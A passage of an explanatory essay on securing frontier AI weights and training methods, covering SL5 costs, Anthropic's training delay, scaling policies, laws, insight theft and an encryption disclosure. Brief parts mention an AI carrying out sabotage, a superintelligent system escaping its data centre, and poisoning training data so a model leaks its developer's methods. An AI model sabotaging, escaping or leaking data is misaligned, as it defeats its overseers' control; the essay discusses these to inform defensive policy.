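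### The cost in research speed and money

Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for the years of preparation, but it may not hold once a developer starts working at SL5. No developer has done so, so nobody knows how large the slowdown would be.

Much of the lost time would probably come from testing and signing every program before it could run near the weights, and from the escorts and paired entry. Safety researchers would lose time too. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the weights, so the draft confines it to the enclaves. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret US programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Moving the engineers next to a remote data centre would also be very hard, because they don't want to live in the desert.

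Nevo estimates a cost of tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Some of the estimated cost would presumably cover chips and electricity that a developer needs anyway, so the extra cost of security should be lower.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has recently accepted a smaller slowdown. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The company postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the delay will last at least six weeks,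 and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. The report adds that no security incident prompted the delay.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it plans to bring more of its research into similarly restricted environments. It had earlier blocked outgoing traffic by default on its clusters and reduced the number of human and automated accounts that could reach the weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

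The clusters have the same purpose as the draft standard's enclaves, but they are meant to make theft harder, which is a more modest aim than SL5. In an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic anticipated needing a standard that would protect weights from states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Anthropic now says such an acceleration may happen.

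Anthropic also found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei calling the number representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry, and reports that other companies have found more with Anthropic's Mythos. The repairs must have closed some routes to the weights, but the total doesn't show how many flaws remain, and a state may need only a few that work together.

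Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. This gives a state fewer suppliers to infiltrate, but it makes the company more dependent on Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, that flaw could appear throughout the new software.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would therefore use up roughly 12% to 23% of the lead over China, while a theft could eliminate Anthropic's entire lead. With a nine-month lead, the delay would preserve more time than it used, on average, if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about 15 percentage points (1.4 months ÷ 9 months).

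This calculation covers only the race with China. The real threshold may be lower, since the delay also allows time for work on the model's behaviour, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Losing ground to American rivals raises the threshold again.

There is also a financial cost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence against the view that investors always punish a developer for slowing down, because many things affect one day's trading.

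### Can any defence stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence could stop a determined state. A state can blackmail an administrator or tamper with a component years before Larkfield buys it. RAND's list of attack methods also includes armed break-in and military takeover, and Larkfield could not hold off an army. Someone who accepts this may conclude that SL5 would waste billions and give its owners false confidence.

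The objection refutes the claim that the weights cannot be stolen, but supporters of SL5 don't make that claim. Amodei writes, about the dangers of AI in general, that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and the draft standard describes its protection only as plausible. Supporters could defend the claim that the weights will probably not be stolen within two years.

The two claims are far apart. "Cannot be stolen" requires the chance of theft to be zero. "Probably not stolen within two years" allows a chance of up to 29% a year, because 0.71 × 0.71 is just over a half. At 10% a year, the weights have an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. (These figures assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but attackers may improve.)

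Delaying the theft of a model by two years would help a lot in a race between states. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, an American model they stole after two years would probably be worse than their own. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, the leader might pull so far ahead that even an old copy would be valuable. The delay helps less against terrorism. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2029 could still do so in 2031, so the delay helps only if people use the two years to prepare.

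Protecting one company isn't enough. If four developers had equally capable models and each faced an independent 10% risk of theft a year, the chance that at least one would lose its weights within two years would be about 57% (1 − 0.81⁴). A state that didn't care whose model it got would attack the developer with the weakest security.

Sceptics have a better argument when they ask how anyone could know that the risk is 10% a year rather than 50%. The quarterly attacks that Nevo proposes would provide some evidence, but slowly. Even if all eight attacks in two years failed, each could have had a 31% chance of success, because eight attacks with those odds would all fail about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). A short exercise also can't simulate a spy who has worked at the company for ten years.

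Even a defence that a state could eventually beat may be worth having. If reaching Larkfield's weights required one of a state's few top-priority operations, the state would have to give up another important target to try. Thiergart similarly argued that better security would at least make attacks much more expensive, but thought that no design could indefinitely contain a superintelligent system trying to escape from its own data centre, though strong containment could buy time to find a better solution.

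## Capability thresholds that call for stricter protection

A security level describes a developer's defences but not what the model behind them can do. Larkfield, the fictional developer, could keep a chess program at SL4 and a model that can design a pandemic virus at SL1. A capability threshold links the two with a rule that if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place first.

Suppose Larkfield decides that if a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, its weights must be protected at SL3 before anyone uses it. Larkfield must then define the ability, test for it, set a standard for the protection, and decide what to do if the model shows the ability in testing before the protection is ready. Testing and this last decision have caused most of the trouble.

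The rule lets a developer promise expensive safeguards without paying for them until a model needs them. It also lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive agree on how to respond if they do. But a developer that waits for a positive test result before it starts building the safeguards will not have them ready in time.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modeled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous microbes behind stricter containment. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, and ASL-3 called for stricter safeguards against both misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, later explaining that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away (Anthropic,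 2026).

The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it will handle and can choose the room accordingly, while a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for models and kept it for sets of safeguards. It also described the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would need a colleague's approval to access the model weights, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic would also plant fake weights to catch intruders.

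Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

By then the company had dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, ASL-4 tests should have existed before the first ASL-3 model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the March 2025 revision removed the promise because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so defining whole levels in advance would add needless complexity. That may be true, but the promise was also a way to get the rules written before the company had a valuable product that they might block.

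Another revision, made in the same month as the activation, narrowed the security standard. The only insiders ASL-3 had not been meant to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat of concern required many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But a single thief could give many people an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

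### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

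Version 3.4, the latest revision, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps this structure. It has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** A model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights.
- **New weapons.** A model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic again promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, but it recommends security of roughly SL4 for the industry.
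- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic will report on its systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen, and names no RAND level.
- **Automated research.** AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including those working on AI itself. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and a complete log of critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour. It recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, with controls on every insider up to the chief executive.

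So for new weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends more security than it promises, since ASL-3 is not meant to stop states.

Even Anthropic's recommendation of "roughly SL4" may be too low for AI that automates research. Anthropic wants developers to argue that no users or thieves, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4, as RAND defines it, does not stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a system that automates AI research would be an obvious priority. Either "roughly SL4" is too weak for Anthropic's aim, or Anthropic assumes that such states will have joined a credible safety regime. The policy allows for the second possibility, since developers under such a regime would not have to treat each other as thieves.

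*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, notes that at the automated research threshold Anthropic commits itself only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are public targets that Anthropic sets, grades and may change, but they can still lead to completed work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October.

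### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

| Threshold | Security required | Restrictions on use | If the safeguard is missing |
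|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon | OpenAI's own High standard, with no RAND level | Safeguards against misuse before release | OpenAI does not release the model |
| OpenAI, Critical: a model could open up new routes to severe harm, for example by helping an expert create a new biological threat | A stricter standard, not yet specified in 2025 | Safeguards during development as well as before release | OpenAI halts development until it has specified the standard |
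| Google DeepMind, weapons and hacking: a model gives attackers enough help to add severe harm | About SL2, as a recommendation | A company body must accept the argument that release is safe | Google does not release the model |
| Google DeepMind, AI research: a model substantially accelerates AI progress, or can fully automate a research team's work | About SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation, as recommendations | The same review, extended to large-scale internal use | Google holds back release and large-scale internal use |

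OpenAI's Critical row has the strictest rule in the table because the rule applies before a model is finished. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking and released it with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

Google DeepMind's framework is more specific about theft than OpenAI's because it uses RAND security levels, which identify the attackers that the defences should stop. OpenAI's framework describes kinds of control, such as layered defences and limited access, but doesn't specify how strong an attacker they should withstand.

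### A model that nobody can measure clearly

An if-then rule works best when a test gives a clear result. In biology, Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But it can't show that the risk is high either, because passing a written test doesn't show that a novice could produce a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

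When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs a default. From October 2024, Anthropic's was to apply the stricter protections unless there was a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. The company says it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but erring on the side of caution is much harder when it requires SL4 or SL5.

Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold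 gain (9 × 9), so doubling the speed means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

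METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up since October 2025, putting it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On this estimate alone, a rule that takes effect when the best estimate reaches 2 would not yet apply. A rule that applies unless the developer can rule out a doubling would already apply, because the interval extends to 2.8. A rule that requires proof of a doubling would not apply until the bottom of the interval passes 2. METR's own staff interpret the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

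Anthropic said in a filing to the US financial regulator on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

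Acting on a forecast makes sense because the statistics lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster.

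Anthropic has also revised the definition as its models approached the threshold. In April 2026, it clarified that the doubling referred to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If AI doubled Larkfield's pace while a chip shortage halved it, Larkfield's progress would look normal and the threshold would not be met. This suits Anthropic's purpose of detecting the start of runaway acceleration, but it is a poor guide to security, because Larkfield's shortage would not reduce what a thief with plenty of chips could gain from its model.

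Meeting the threshold activated Anthropic's own plan, and it also requires the company to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such capable models. It did not require Anthropic to reach SL4 before continuing. A strict if-then rule requiring SL4 would have forced the company to stop, since it was reportedly still at or just below SL3. Instead, Anthropic only delayed its next model.

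### A rival that carries on

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the strict rule is that the world may be less safe if one developer stops alone. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research.

Whether this is right depends on how much safer a careful developer makes the others. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. If both carry on and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.80). If Larkfield stops and the rival carries on, the chance is 20%. Stopping is therefore better unless Larkfield's presence lowers the rival's risk to below about 16% (1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95).

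Anthropic can point to some influence of this kind. Its rivals adopted frameworks after it did, and some also adopted filters against biological weapons like those it developed for ASL-3. But a strong competitor can also push its rivals to hurry, which would raise their risk. The invented figures can't show which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either one.

The case for stopping is weaker if theft is the only concern. If the rival's model is just as capable and less well guarded, a thief will probably steal that one, so Larkfield's restraint changes little. If Larkfield is well ahead, its restraint protects something a thief could not get elsewhere.

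In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then be able to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic also promises to delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

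Neither duty to delay applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the most likely situation, given Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is also where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, as its six-week delay shows.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reservations. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than that developer's. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Developers could therefore all delay stricter protection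 while each waits for evidence that the others are careful.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics say that version 3 is a worse policy and that Anthropic broke a promise by adopting it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change in advance but argued that it had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon". He thought this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in future.

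Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, had expected it to upset people. On the day version 3.0 came out, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

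One commenter on the same post said that impression came partly from Anthropic's own staff. He recalled employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and inviting him to hold the company to it. One person's memory can't show how common such assurances were, but Anthropic called the 2025 policy "a public commitment" in its opening lines, so readers could learn this from the policy itself. Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind, but people had good reason to think it wouldn't do so under ordinary competitive pressure.

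Anthropic gives three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. The tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest requirements, on the scale of RAND's SL5, might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

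These reasons explain why Anthropic could not both keep the promise and keep pace with its rivals, but whether it should have chosen to keep pace depends on the disputed claim that stopping alone does more harm than good. In a second post, thezvi called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also cited Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who thought that if Anthropic did not follow its own industry recommendations, its experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed.

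### What the law requires

A law could solve the problem of acting alone by binding every developer at once, but existing laws only require them all to have a plan.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a required security level, so Larkfield could comply by publishing and following a plan that falls well short of SL4.

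The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the infrastructure they run on. Developers may sign the Act's code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, which must include at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They then take matching measures, such as limiting access to the weights and checking for insider threats. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It comes closer than SB 53 to an if-then rule, because signatories must consider what their models can do when they set their security goal, but developers still choose the level of security.

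If a law makes developers keep their published promises, they have a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

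In November, Amodei called for a law that would go much further. Developers would have to assess security and other risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The law would restore the if-then rule and apply it to every developer it covered. In October, Calvin had complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress set an enormously high bar for the government to block a system.

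## Methods and discoveries that are hard to keep secret

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead, because a rival that learns its training methods can build a comparable model. RAND's 2024 scale leaves that risk out, so the organisation added a second scale in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an "algorithmic insight" as any technique, method or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further on people's judgements of its answers. The definition excludes weights, chips, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

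### What a stolen method is worth

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in one year (2¹·⁵) and 8 in two years (2³).

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has methods two years ahead of a rival's. If the rival stole them all, it could match the performance of its own planned model with an eighth of the computing power. A single method would be worth much less, and its value would fall once others discovered it independently, which can take from weeks to years.

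Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model. A thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can use a stolen training method in every model it trains afterwards, and a thief without them can sell the method to someone who has them. Training methods are therefore most useful to states and rival companies. Criminals and terrorists might gain more from methods for improving a finished model, because these are cheap and work on open-weight models.

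Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how methods can make up for scarce hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, though DeepSeek reportedly used about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The gap is less dramatic than this suggests, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example is not evidence that DeepSeek stole any methods.

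### How a method gets out

The limit of 1 megabit a second would stretch the theft of Larkfield's weights to about 93 days, but it would delay the theft of a 1,000-character method by only eight thousandths of a second. An employee could also remember the method. Participants in RAND's study thought that an idea as compact as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other methods take up tens of thousands of lines of code and are harder to steal, but the most valuable methods are not always the largest.

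RAND lists 44 attack vectors for insights, in the same nine categories as for weights. Most come from the earlier list, and six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model collects or gives away its developer's methods

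The 20 experts in the study worried most about bribed or blackmailed employees, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Methods can also leak inside the company. If Larkfield gave an AI coding assistant access to all its code, one team could learn another team's secrets by asking the assistant for help.

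These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack could work, rather than that it would usually succeed.

Selling a product can also reveal a method. Once a company released a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, competitors could see that the idea worked and try to reproduce it.

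### The five insight security levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. Each includes the measures of the matching weights level, and a developer can aim for a higher level for insights than for weights, or the reverse. The main additional measure is compartmentalisation, in which employees learn only the parts of a method they need for their work.

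At **ISL1**, Larkfield applies basic security wherever its methods are stored, including code, documents and employees' devices. At **ISL2**, it begins to separate information, so researchers can see another team's work only if they need it. Neither level disrupts research much, and RAND thinks most leading developers may already have many of these measures.

At **ISL3**, Larkfield makes the separation formal. It classifies documents by sensitivity, divides its network into segments, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to detect insider threats. A researcher who used to browse every team's results might now have to ask for them. RAND expects staff to notice these constraints but thinks an ordinary company could still manage them.

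**ISL4** and **ISL5** are meant to protect against attacks by states. Employees are vetted to government standards and work in isolated facilities shielded against stray radio signals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Suppliers learn only part of what they are contributing to. ISL5 requires the strictest separation. Some measures at these two levels might need government help and years of preparation.

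An invented example shows why RAND relies so much on compartmentalisation. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1% chance a year of giving it away, by accident or on purpose. If 100 people know it, the chance of a leak within a year is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Now suppose Larkfield splits the method among four teams of 25 and tells only five leaders how the parts fit together. The chance that all four teams leak in the same year is about 0.2%, so nearly all the remaining risk, about 5%, comes from the leaders. (This assumes that leaks are independent and that one part is useless alone. A method that fits into one sentence can't be split at all.)

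The measures probably disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does. Larkfield can lock up a file and let its researchers talk freely about everything else, but to protect a method it has to restrict what they discuss. A researcher may never learn that someone on another team has already solved the same problem. Hiring also becomes slower and the pool of candidates smaller, especially if vetting excludes foreign citizens. Researchers who want to publish or speak at conferences may prefer another employer.

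### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only customer accounts, not the other model's weights or methods. A rival that used 1,000 accounts and asked 100 questions a day from each would have a million answers in ten days. At 500 words each, the answers would fill about 3 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the size of the one-terabyte weights file. Larkfield's imagined public service sends out that much text every two and a half minutes, so the volume alone would not reveal the copying. Larkfield would have to look for suspicious patterns among its accounts and check who its customers are.

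The rival gets less than a thief would. It needs a reasonably capable model of its own to start from, and it can learn only from the answers that Larkfield's model gives customers. It doesn't get abilities that never appear in those answers, or the methods that produced them.

Larkfield could also hide the model's working notes and send only final answers, which would give anyone trying to copy the model less to learn from. But the notes can help outside researchers see why a model gave a dangerous or dishonest answer, so hiding them from everyone makes the model harder to check.

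### The encryption findings of December 2026

A very capable model can also make discoveries that are dangerous in the wrong hands. The clearest case so far is the discoveries by AI companies that prompted the US agencies' December warning about cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

In a joint statement of 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies wrote that the latest American models had solved some previously unsolved mathematical problems, and that this ability had implications for cryptography. They described the companies' discoveries only as affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

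That assessment does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one later. The agencies did not name the companies or describe the discoveries. They implied that AI models had made the discoveries but did not say so.

In a separate release on the same day, the NSA sounded more alarmed. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data*. Powerful quantum computers could break much of today's encryption because they can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. The NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such machines. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA does not state in its guidance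 that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it wants operators to abandon.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that outside experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But experts who have not seen the undisclosed findings can't say much about them. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details yet.

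Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two American post-quantum standards, which it found using unreleased Claude models. Experts thought the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

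### Hide it, tell the defenders, or publish it?

If a company tells nobody about a weakness in encryption, nobody will repair it, and the secret is safe only until someone else finds it. If the chance of that were 5% a month, it would be about 46% within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 91% within four years (1 − 0.95⁴⁸). Yet the US government has set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for converting its most important systems to new encryption, and its agencies have until 2035 to finish. A discovery made with AI may be especially easy to repeat, since rival developers have models of similar ability.

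CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that someone could steal any code-breaking methods that AI companies discover. A company at or just below SL3 probably couldn't keep such a method from a determined state, which would then know about the weakness it exploits while the people exposed to that weakness did not.

Telling only the defenders works well if a few of them can fix the problem for everyone, as when one company repairs its web browser. Encryption is much harder to repair because nearly every organisation uses it. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, as saying that 95% of the digital certificates his company saw among its customers used an older standard, RSA-2048, and that none was post-quantum. Some devices have cryptography that can't be changed after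 manufacture, so their owners will have to replace the devices.

The American agencies compromised by publicising the remedy and withholding the discoveries. They could do this because the NSA already recommended the remedy. But an organisation that doesn't know which system is weak can't repair that system first, and it may not believe the warning. Delaying repairs does permanent damage, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read when they can. If a hospital uses weak encryption in 2029 to send a record that must stay private for 20 years, anyone who has stored the record and learns to decrypt it before 2049 can expose the patient's information.

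Publication lets outsiders find mistakes in a discovery and its proposed remedy. Anthropic's published finding lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind the two affected standards. Organisations now moving to those standards have good reason to know this, and to choose systems that let them replace one method with another. The attack was not practical, so publishing it gave little help to criminals.

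The case for publication is much weaker if an attack works immediately and the fix takes years. It is weaker still if there is no fix, as with a recipe for a virus that no existing vaccine can stop. Even then, the people trying to develop a vaccine would need some of the details. For encryption, the most defensible course is usually to first tell the people who can build the fix, then announce the fix as soon as it is ready, and publish the discovery once the most exposed systems are safe. There is less reason to wait if others are likely to find the weakness soon.

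The company that makes a discovery should not decide alone when to publish it, because it might delay to protect its reputation or publish early to impress investors. A government has conflicts of interest too. The NSA protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness in encryption that nobody else knows about is useful to it. The same encryption protects people in other countries, who have no say in what the company or the government decides.

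Anthropic showed its finding to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers, before publishing it. Such a group can check whether the discovery is real and whether the danger justifies delaying publication. If a publication date were set in advance and only an independent group could postpone it, a company or agency would find it harder to keep a discovery secret indefinitely.

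### What secrecy costs outside checks

Outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims if the evidence is secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that explaining the company's speed-up would help others go faster.

That is a stronger argument against publication than against private inspection. In the example above, 100 people knew Larkfield's method and the chance of a leak was 63% a year. Telling five evaluators would raise that chance to 65%, if they were as careful as the staff. If only the five leaders knew the method, telling five evaluators would raise the chance from about 5% to about 10%. So a developer that shares a method widely among its own staff has little reason to withhold it from a few carefully chosen evaluators. Other people couldn't repeat the work themselves, so they would still have to trust the evaluators.

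Secrecy can also hold back safety research. Christiano and Amodei were among the researchers who published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had stolen the core techniques before publication could have made every later language model they trained more useful and better aligned with people's intentions. By the same reasoning, if the inventors had kept RLHF secret, other developers would have lacked a way to make their models behave better. Because RLHF made models both more useful and easier to direct, a rule to publish safety methods and keep the rest secret would not have settled whether to publish RLHF.

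RAND takes no position on which insights developers should protect, and calls the question of whether to spread general improvements "highly contested". Developers can still publish a lot that doesn't reveal how to train a better model, such as what their safety tests measured, how the model scored and where its safeguards failed. Companies have a harder time supporting claims about how much AI is speeding up their research without revealing their methods, because those methods may be the best evidence.

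## Tampering and hidden loyalties

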